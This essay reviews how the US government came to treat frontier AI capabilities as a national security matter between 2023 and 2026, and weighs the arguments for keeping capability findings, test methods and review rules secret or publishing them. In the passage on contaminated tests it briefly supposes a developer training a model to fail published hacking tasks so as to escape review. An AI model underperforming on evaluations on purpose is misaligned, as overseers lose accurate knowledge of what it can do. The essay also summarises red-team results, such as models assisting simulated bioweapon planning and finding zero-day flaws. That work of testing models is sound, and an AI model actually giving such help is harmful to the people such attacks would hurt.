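# National security and the publication of frontier AI capabilities

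## How AI capability became a national security matter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some years these companies announced what a new model could do much as other software firms do, with test scores and a demonstration on launch day. Between 2023 and 2026 governments, above all that of the United States, increasingly viewed such announcements through a national security framing, meaning that they treated AI policy chiefly as a question of protecting the state from adversaries and keeping a lead over them. By the summer of 2026 American intelligence agencies had run a commercial model against their own classified networks, and the president had ordered officials to draw up a secret test for deciding which future models the government should see early.

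### What a government or a company can restrict

People who argue about secrecy in AI often mean different things by it. A government or company can restrict findings about a model, methods of testing it, access to it, or the rules officials use to review it, and any one of these can stay open while the others are restricted. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and declined to release to the public, provides an example of each.

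The best-known findings about what Mythos Preview can do concern hacking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-day flaws (software weaknesses still unknown to the maker) in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had tested before. Those results are public, but Anthropic has not disclosed what a Mythos model found on classified American systems, and the agencies have said little about it.

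A tester can publish a score without publishing the test method, which is the set of tasks, prompts and procedures that produced it. The public has a very rough finding from the classified exercise and knows almost nothing about the method. Officials have not disclosed which systems the model was tested against, as International Business Times UK pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, and nobody has explained what counted as a success.

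The public could read about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and government bodies use it. This scheme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them.

Review rules are the criteria, timetable and legal basis a government uses to examine a model before release. President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark, so the developer of a successor to Mythos Preview has to ask the government whether its model exceeds the threshold. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in late June that the government had released none of the procedures, standards or definitions that would apply.

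Someone can agree with Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview away from criminals, which is a position on access, without believing that the test results or the review rules should also be secret.

Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. Mythos 5 followed in June, together with Fable 5, a version with added safeguards for public use. Several accounts do not distinguish between the two Mythos models. HSF Kramer, for instance, dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, and press reports about the classified exercise mostly refer to "Mythos" without a version.

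### Who produces the information

Most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from its developer, which tests the model before release and describes the results in a system card, a report on its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Developers have some reason to be thorough and some reason not to be. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried something unusual and tested each other's models. As The Decoder reported in *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons, with little resistance. That is the sort of finding a company may be slow to volunteer about its own product. (Both companies stressed that these were artificial stress tests, and Anthropic conceded that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.)

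Government institutes are a newer source. The British and American ones date from about the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and by December 2024 they had begun testing models from three leading companies before deployment (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, 2024). The American institute, now part of a Commerce Department centre known for most of this period as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), obtained its access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These covered new models before and after release, but they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI published some evaluations but halted its reports in 2026.

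Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research make up a third group. Zelikow and colleagues gave the usual argument for having them, that companies "should not grade their own homework" and that agencies may lack the expertise or infrastructure to do all the evaluation themselves. But independent evaluators can test only what a developer lets them test, and the government faces the same limit. In *After Mythos*, a security policy memo written after the April announcement, Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino observed that the existing agreements appear to cover only models that a company intends to release. Such agreements could miss a stronger model that a developer uses internally and hasn't disclosed.

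### A reporting duty under a defence statute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model whose abilities could pose serious security risks. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for the national defence.

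Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who held the model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model) and how they protected them. They also had to submit results from red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to submit results on four dangers: helping non-state actors seeking biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model might replicate itself.

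Until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that limit would need about twelve days at full capacity to reach the general model threshold. Training compute served as a proxy for capability because officials could count it before a model existed.

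Before the order, developers chose whether to share red-team results with the government. Afterwards, the government could demand them under a national defence law. This changed the status of capability findings, but only to a limited extent, because section 4.2 did not require developers to publish their results or prevent them from doing so.

Several other passages in Biden's order look different after the events of 2026. Section 4.3 gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects in which AI, such as large language models, would help find and fix flaws in government software and networks. The government was therefore considering using commercial models on its own systems two and a half years before anyone had heard of Mythos. Section 4.4 called for a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with recommendations on overseeing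 the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models concerned. Section 4.2 invoked the president's emergency economic powers to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that malicious hackers could use. The security framing thus predates Trump's second term, though in 2023 it shared an order with much else, from watermarking to consensus standards for industry.

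### The memorandum and the Manhattan Project

Biden's 2023 order called for a follow-up document on national security, and on 24 October 2024 he issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which mainly concerned how the government should use AI for its own purposes. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the think tank CSIS, highlighted the reasoning in the memorandum's first section, where the administration wrote that large language models and similar systems might transform "the national security mission" and that the government must urgently consider how. The 2023 order had treated frontier AI mostly as a source of risk built by others, while the memorandum also treated it as something the security services needed.

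The memorandum made a civilian body, the US AI Safety Institute, the main point of contact for private developers and required it to set up voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before deployment, according to the law firm Covington (2024). FedScoop reported that the institute's target was to run preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their public release. Zelikow and colleagues describe the institute as a kind of hub that could also do classified work with the security agencies. From then on, the public could not expect to see everything the government learned about models. An analyst told FedScoop that the memorandum's reach, from the National Science Foundation to the intelligence community, reflected how far the definition of national security had evolved over a decade.

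A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation for 2024. It defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for deciding whose orders American factories fill first.

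The key findings on Chinese AI in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) do not establish the kind of race that the proposal depends on. They cover chips, cloud computing, models and data, and do not report a Chinese programme to build AGI. The commissioners judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success" across the main aspects of the competition. The proposal nonetheless fitted the political mood. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners in February, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in Congress or the new administration in regulating the industry.

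In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues made a less dramatic and probably more influential argument. They wrote that people had come to equate "AI safety" with checking private firms' products, but that defence required asking what the worst people in the world might do with the most advanced models, including models that no Western company had made. They took no position on whether AGI was near, but they warned against complacency about American leadership because the best open-weights model (one whose weights anybody can download) might by then be Chinese. On this view, the government needs to evaluate threats for itself and needs secret data for part of that work, two points that came up again in 2026.

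### From safety to security in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty under which the government could compel developers to hand over security-relevant findings. Yet the new administration soon spoke of AI in security terms more than its predecessor had. Over the following year and a half, CAISI and the agencies relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to learn about American models.

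In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became CAISI. The new names narrowed the question each institute was meant to answer, although both went on testing models much as before. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack.

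The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to examine Chinese models too. This restored part of what the 2023 order had set up, but relied on cooperation instead of compulsion.

The companies also built closer ties with national security agencies. By August 2025, The Decoder reported, Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the Department of Defense to develop models for government use and was working with the national nuclear laboratories. It had also formed a national security advisory council that included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting Secretary of Defense. About six months later, Anthropic and the Department of Defense were in open conflict.

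### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. It did this by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Procurement officials have such labels for suppliers whose products might let an adversary spy on or sabotage defence systems, but here the Pentagon (which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) applied one to an American company over its terms of sale.

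Around the same time, the government proposed new contract terms that would let it use the AI tools it bought for any lawful purpose. Anthropic went to court over the designation, and HSF Kramer expected rulings in late summer or autumn.

Until then, the security framing had been about dangerous capability or about China. The designation added the idea that a developer's own restrictions on use could count as a threat to national security. It had nothing to do with publishing findings, so it is not evidence that the government was suppressing them. But it does affect how literally to take the word "voluntary" in what followed, since every developer now knew what could happen to it if it disagreed with the government.

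### Mythos Preview, and an order at the second attempt

Anthropic announced in April that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) said the news "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington". Earlier discussion of dangerous capabilities had mostly been about future models, but now a company was forgoing sales of a finished product, and a government institute in another country agreed that the product was unusual. Rosen and Covino wrote that the disclosure had strengthened the case for government action, but they warned readers not to focus on one model, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly already shown similar abilities.

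The White House had an executive order ready within weeks. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed an altered version privately on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two texts and found two notable differences. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners (organisations that get early access, usually to repair software). The signed order gives 30 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of consultation, which in the draft went straight to the director of the standards institute below him.

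Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry and thought the order was otherwise substantially the same as its drafts. He wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war". The government still sets the standard for which models count, and the fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory remains. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) emphasized what had been removed. Cooksey's reading fits the texts better, at least on BGR's comparison, because the parts that survived give the security agencies a role.

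The order, numbered 14409, justifies that role in general terms, saying that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also raises "new national security considerations" that call for coordinated action. It sets up a voluntary review focused on the cyber capability of what it calls covered frontier models, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats that statement and lists publication and release among the activities that need no permit. Ten days later, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until the end of the month.

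### Senator Warner's statement

On 11 June, the day before that directive, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The Next Web reported that his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Warner's remark was repeated around the world, often as a claim that an AI had hacked the NSA.

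The best check on Warner's claim came twelve days later, when an unnamed American official spoke to the Associated Press for *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official confirmed that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run tests through Project Glasswing and that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Warner's phrase "broke into" implies that it did exploit them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

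Some of the alarm arose because social media users stripped the context from a quotation of Warner that *The Economist* had reported accurately, as Straight Arrow News explained in *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The Next Web stressed that this was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation tests its own defences, and that no one claims an intruder compromised a real system. The result also calls for caution because no official has said where the test started, and a network's owner can start one from inside, with knowledge and permissions that an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

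The remaining evidence is a general's remark, as a senator remembered it, and one anonymous official's confirmation of a weaker version. This is some evidence that the model finds flaws quickly in hard targets, as the public findings from April would suggest, but poor evidence for "almost all". It is also not certain which model was involved. Mythos Preview is much more likely, because it had been available to Glasswing partners since April, while Mythos 5 had been out for only a couple of days when Warner spoke.

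Retellings often omitted Warner's purpose. He was arguing that evaluation of frontier models before release should be mandatory, a requirement left out of the order just issued on 2 June. He supported this public argument with a secret finding that his listeners could not test, so anyone who disagreed had to argue without knowing what the exercise had shown.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026). That autumn the Commerce Department's CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

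The appointment continues a trend seen throughout the period, though it shows little about what the new body will do. In 2023, the Secretary of Commerce was to collect findings about frontier models. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. In October, the head of the intelligence community was given the job of leading on the most advanced AI. The civilian centre still exists, but officials whose ordinary work is secret now make more of the decisions.

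### Why it happened

People give several causes for all this, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality.

Measured cyber capability is the best candidate explanation for the events of 2026. An announcement in April was followed by a draft order in May and a signed order in June, and cyber capability determines which models are covered. UK AISI made its own assessment, so the measurement does not rest on Anthropic's word alone. Warner's statement came nine days after Trump signed the order, so it cannot have influenced the public debate that led to it, though Rudd may have told the White House the same thing sooner. Capability explains much less about the earlier steps. The 2023 threshold was based on computing power, and Biden adopted it when no one could point to a model with such abilities.

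Experts have also disputed how unusual the measured capability was. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the administration asking it to lift the export directive. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good". Many of them used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. They had an interest in getting their tools back, but they were also the people best placed to compare the models. Their claim and UK AISI's can both be true, because the institute was comparing Mythos with models it had tested earlier, and other models had been catching up. If the experts are right, special treatment for a single company's model is harder to justify, but the security concern about the capability itself is no smaller and may be greater.

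Rivalry with China runs through every stage, under both presidents, and nobody doubts that officials believed in it. The US-China Commission said so outright, and Rosen and Covino put China's AI ecosystem about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, close enough to worry planners. But the rivalry explains particular policies poorly, because people on opposite sides invoke it. The Commission wanted a government programme to go faster. Rosen and Covino wanted stronger protection for model weights and closer monitoring of Chinese progress. The experts who signed the June letter argued that taking good defensive tools away from Americans would help the country's adversaries. Since the rivalry can support all three positions, it cannot explain why the administration chose a 30-day voluntary review.

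Military demand is the best-documented cause, with evidence in the 2024 memorandum, the $200 million contract, the proposed procurement terms and the designation of Anthropic. On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump also issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directed the security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". HSF Kramer summed up the resulting policy as unfettered access for the government and less access for others, especially abroad. Military demand explains the fight over terms of use well but the pre-release review only in part, and the two sometimes conflicted. For example, *The New York Times*, as relayed by Reuters, reported that the NSA itself had lost access to Mythos amid the dispute, although The Next Web wrote that the agency had authority to keep using it.

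The last explanation is company lobbying, and the evidence for it is mostly second-hand. The texts confirm that the review was cut from 90 days to 30, and BGR reports that some in the industry had pressed for 14. The claim that Sacks stopped the May signing is qualified with "reportedly" and comes from a lobbying firm, which has reason to find such interventions important. Companies also pushed in different directions. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter calling for more regulation to block unsafe deployment of powerful models, while other companies were complaining that the order was already too demanding. Lobbying seems to have changed the length of the review and the date of the signature. No one has produced evidence that it created the security framing, which was in the Defense Production Act clause of 2023, before there was a review to lobby about.

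## The case for keeping capability findings secret

American officials began withholding a good deal about frontier models in June 2026 and have said little about why. Most of the reasons on record concern review rules. In early August the White House told AI companies that it would not publish its framework for examining models before release. Defenders of that decision cited national security and the fact that the document was still evolving, according to Mitchell's Daily Signal article *SCOOP* (2026). The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

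Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. The White House in effect claimed that the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. That is hard to dispute as a general rule, since agencies hold huge numbers of unpublished, unclassified papers. But it only shows that the government may withhold the framework, and gives no reason why it should.

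By the end of October the government had to give legal grounds for withholding the records, because the group Protect Democracy had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1 (classified information), 3 (information protected by another statute) and 5 (privileged discussion inside the government), according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The grounds given in August, that the document was unfinished and that national security was at stake, fit Exemptions 5 and 1 fairly well. But Exemption 1 is an odd choice for a document that was reportedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or the August reports may have been wrong.

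Officials have given less explanation for keeping capability findings secret. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. That explains the timing but little else, and White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that the entire administration was working closely together. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. A reader could accept that warning and still want the findings published. Writers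 outside government have made a fuller case for secrecy, and the best known of them was mainly worried about theft.

### Laboratories secured like weapons programmes

On 4 June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner released a book-length manuscript, "Situational Awareness", which predicted AGI by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind this forecast needed more scrutiny. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the secrets of AGI would become "the United States' most important national defense secrets" and deserved the same treatment as blueprints for the B-21 bomber. He said companies were protecting them about as well as a start-up protects its business software.

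He wanted to protect model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI. He estimated that keeping the algorithmic secrets from China could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. His proposals included data centres with no outside connection, researchers working in SCIFs (sealed rooms for handling classified material), security clearances, approval from several people before any code runs, and constant mock attacks by the NSA or a similar body. He thought that only the government could organise all this. He answered the objection that it would slow research by arguing that, although a company that slows itself by 10 percent may lose to its rivals, the country as a whole is better off making 90 percent of the progress than having its lead stolen.

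Researchers have since studied how to secure frontier AI in practice. RAND had found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites this finding in support of more state involvement. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, then compared four approaches for AI developers. It rated standards set by law as the most secure and most burdensome for industry, and voluntary collaboration as the least secure and least burdensome. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes fortress-like data centres modelled on SCIFs, the facilities the US government uses to handle classified information.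 *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese "trojan horses" could enter such buildings through existing supply chains. A task force of about 40 people from across the industry is trying to give American laboratories the option of "security level 5" within three years, according to its co-lead's talk *Security*.

None of this requires anyone to hide a test score. Aschenbrenner's proposal restricts model access in the strictest sense, by controlling who can obtain the weights. It also covers algorithmic secrets, which are instructions for building a model, not findings about one. A laboratory could have all its researchers work in a SCIF and still publish a system card. Mitch and colleagues list transparency and the engagement of affected parties among the principles that make companies more likely to comply with a security regime. People who cite Aschenbrenner in favour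 of keeping findings secret therefore need a further argument.

### What a finding tells an adversary

Aschenbrenner's chapter opens with a historical case for secrecy, an account of an evening meeting of physicists quoted from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard described data from Columbia University suggesting that each nuclear fission releases at least two more neutrons, so a bomb might be possible. Edward Teller recalled that he and others wanted to continue the research but keep the results from the Nazis. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

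In autumn 1940, Enrico Fermi finished measuring how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. His results suggested that it would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no published figure to check his against, and they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes that this choice doomed their project.

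Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. An attacker has limited money and few skilled people, and does not know in advance which attacks a new model makes possible.
2. A precise finding, for example that a model broke into a certain kind of network within hours, answers that question for nothing.
3. The attacker can obtain or build a model of similar ability before defenders have repaired the weakness.
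4. Therefore, whoever holds such a finding should keep it secret, at least until defenders have finished the repairs.

Aschenbrenner's best example, Fermi's graphite figure, supports keeping methods secret more than it supports keeping capability findings secret. He thinks this figure changed the war. Engineers could use it to choose a material, so it is more like an algorithmic secret. The neutron count is closer to a capability finding because it showed that a chain reaction was possible.

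How much a finding helps an attacker depends on its detail. A foreign intelligence service would learn little it had not already guessed from the statement that a model is good at finding software flaws. If the result also includes the type of target, the time taken and the cost, a planner can use it to budget for an operation. Armed forces often make a similar distinction when they announce a new bomber but keep its exact performance secret.

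The third premise holds only for some adversaries. A criminal gang without access to a comparable model can't use the finding yet, but a state close behind the frontier can. In 2025, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cited estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind. Aschenbrenner himself, describing the laboratories, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's guess that Chinese spies have fully penetrated them. If that's right, a developer that withholds a finding keeps it from American defenders and newspapers but not from China. Secrecy about findings would have to wait until the laboratories were secure.

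In its strongest form, the argument for secrecy covers only precise capability findings about attacks that defenders cannot yet stop, and the parts of a test method, such as the prompts, that would let a reader repeat those attacks. It does not apply to review rules.

### Tests that a model has already seen

The argument for keeping test methods secret is simpler, because publishing a test can make later results unreliable. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so if a test's tasks and solutions are online, a model may reproduce the answers from memory. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, officials publish the tasks, and next year's model solves 90. Nobody can say how much of the gain is skill and how much is recall. A developer could also train a model to fail the published tasks, and might have a motive to do so, since a high cyber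 score brings a model under review.

The argument is that a test measures a model's ability only if the model has not already been exposed to its tasks. Publishing the tasks exposes later models to them, so officials who want to reuse a test should keep its tasks secret.

Even Neil Chilson, a critic of the administration and head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark. But he mocked the idea of a secret process and saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a precedent for separating the two. For decades, American export rules have stated public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out whether the rules applied to it without seeing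 how officials would examine its product.

Contamination is a reason to protect test methods and nothing else. An agency can report that a model solved 40 of 100 undisclosed tasks without revealing any of them. The argument doesn't justify hiding thresholds either. Developers who know a threshold may stop just short of it, but a government worried about dangerous capability should welcome that if the test is sound, and keeping the tasks hidden keeps it sound.

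### Knowing first

Reed Albergotti defended the unpublished framework in a column for Semafor in August 2026. He did not think that the review could certify a model as safe. Its real use, he wrote, was to give the government "a head start on what's coming", which could be valuable for both cyber offence and cyber defence and was "something you'd want to keep private anyway". Spelled out, the reasoning is:

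1. A new model can expose weaknesses in a state's own systems, and repairing them takes time.
2. It can also expose weaknesses in foreign systems, which intelligence agencies can use only until the owners repair them.
3. Publishing what the model can do encourages foreign attackers to hurry and foreign owners to start repairs.
4. Therefore, the state should learn of the capability first and keep it to itself for a time.

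A list of the vulnerabilities that Mythos found in the classified exercise, for example, would greatly help any hostile intelligence service. It is hard to imagine a reasonable person asking the NSA to publish that list before the flaws were fixed.

The Cipher Brief article adds the worry that Chinese hackers who broke into an American laboratory could end up knowing more than American security officials do about models the company uses internally and has not released. It recommends that the government learn about internal models directly from developers, including models that no one intends to release, and share intelligence about foreign hackers through classified and unclassified channels. It also wants agencies to publish security guidance and update it regularly. Because the article is concerned with who learns about capabilities first, its argument is compatible with informing the public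 later.

How long to delay publication depends on the reason for secrecy. The need to repair flaws justifies a delay only until the repairs are finished, while intelligence work could justify silence for as long as the target remains ignorant, which may be years. The two aims can also conflict. American banks and hospitals run much of the same software as foreign ministries, so a flaw that an agency saves for spying leaves them vulnerable too.

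The argument applies to findings from tests on government systems, findings about offensive use, and early model access for the state. Albergotti used it to defend unpublished review rules, but it doesn't apply to them, because the government can have its 30 days of access to a model whether or not the public knows the criteria officials use to request that access.

### A reviewer who keeps confidences

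Under a voluntary review, officials learn about an unreleased model largely from what its developer chooses to share. Developers will share less if they expect rivals, litigants or journalists to see the information. The reviewer should therefore promise secrecy and keep that promise, because a reputation for discretion removes this fear.

No official seems to have made this argument explicitly, though the design of the American review is consistent with it. Nobody is required to publish the results or name the companies that took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review "productive". The government reportedly keeps submitted models in high-security environments and logs everyone's access (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).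 Mitch and colleagues write that government and industry could share intelligence and other information without new legislation. They also expected uneven results, since a voluntary scheme reaches only the firms that want to take part.

CAISI's record counts against the claim that developers need secrecy before they will cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the centre while it was publishing assessments. When officials halted the reports, OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power and publicly called for it to have more resources, according to the Hindustan Times. The centre may have left out whatever the companies most wanted to protect. But OpenAI, at least, evidently preferred a reviewer that published to the arrangement that was replacing it.

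Confidentiality makes most sense for trade secrets and for findings about unreleased models. After release, customers can often discover for themselves what the developer told the reviewer. Keeping the review rules secret, however, could lead companies to share less. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms that had not attended the White House briefing might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

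### Whether secrecy hides poor work

Keeping a review secret invites the suspicion that it is a bad one, and Albergotti partly agreed with the critics. Governments do not approve medicines by secret methods, he wrote, and keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence. But he argued that the government is not hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which were useful but dangerous and took decades of regulation and science to make safe. A crude review can still give useful early warning, but it does not certify that an AI system is safe.

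This is probably an accurate description of the science, but it undermines his case for secrecy. If the framework is still rudimentary, publishing it would reveal little. Albergotti also wrote that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does. If so, officials have much to gain from showing outsiders a draft.

Aschenbrenner gave a different answer, which concerned oversight of secret work. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge of AGI in some form. He argued that courts, laws and constitutional checks have restrained state power for hundreds of years, whereas AI companies' special governance structures failed their first test. Partly for that reason, he expected Congress to be involved. On this view, legislators, judges and officials with security clearances scrutinize secret work, as they do nuclear weapons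 work, and the public does not need to see the findings.

That is a serious reply, and its strength depends on the state of the institutions. In November 2026 the government's testing centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Aschenbrenner himself was not confident that a government project would be competent. In his account of the early atomic bomb effort, the first American uranium committee took months to give Fermi $6,000, and in 1941 it ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Szilard thought officials had delayed the project by at least a year, but he could hardly say so in public while the work was secret.

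## The case for publishing capability findings, in full or in part

Some critics of the American government's secrecy in 2026 wanted officials to publish capability findings by default and justify each exception. Others would have let the government keep the tests and many of the findings classified, as long as it published its rules for reviewing models. Hardly anyone called for full disclosure, and several critics conceded a good deal to the security agencies before objecting.

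### Two letters about CAISI's reports

On 30 June 2026, a few weeks after CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings benefit later researchers and the many outside groups that test models. For example, if CAISI reports that a model finds a certain kind of flaw, other testers can try the model on their own tasks, and if their results differ greatly from CAISI's, they know that at least one test is faulty.

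Budd also pointed to CAISI's published research on serious security vulnerabilities in the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He argued that American businesses could use it to avoid unsafe products. He praised the NSA's expertise and shared the administration's worry about foreign theft of American technology. He asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

The DeepSeek example is a good one because anyone, including a foreign attacker, can download the model and test it. An American agency that withholds the model's weaknesses therefore mostly hides them from American customers. The example is less useful for an unreleased American model, which outside businesses aren't yet choosing and attackers can't yet examine. For such a model, Budd can cite only the benefit to research, which he has to weigh against the head start that secrecy gives defenders. He also needs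 CAISI to publish findings about American models if readers are to trust its findings about Chinese ones, because they would reasonably see a series of reports only on the faults of foreign products as advertising.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He made the complaint in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, released in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study this and to publish "as appropriate". Khanna said that the failure to publish left the US government with a critical gap in assessing the safety of Chinese AI.

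The argument as he put it doesn't quite follow, because officials can read a report they have not published. It works better for Congress. Khanna had to write to a cabinet secretary to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, and whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all. Legislators vote on budgets and laws for these risks, and they cannot judge findings they have not seen. A classified briefing would help, but members either could not repeat in public what they had learned or, like Warner in June, would be citing a finding that nobody could check.

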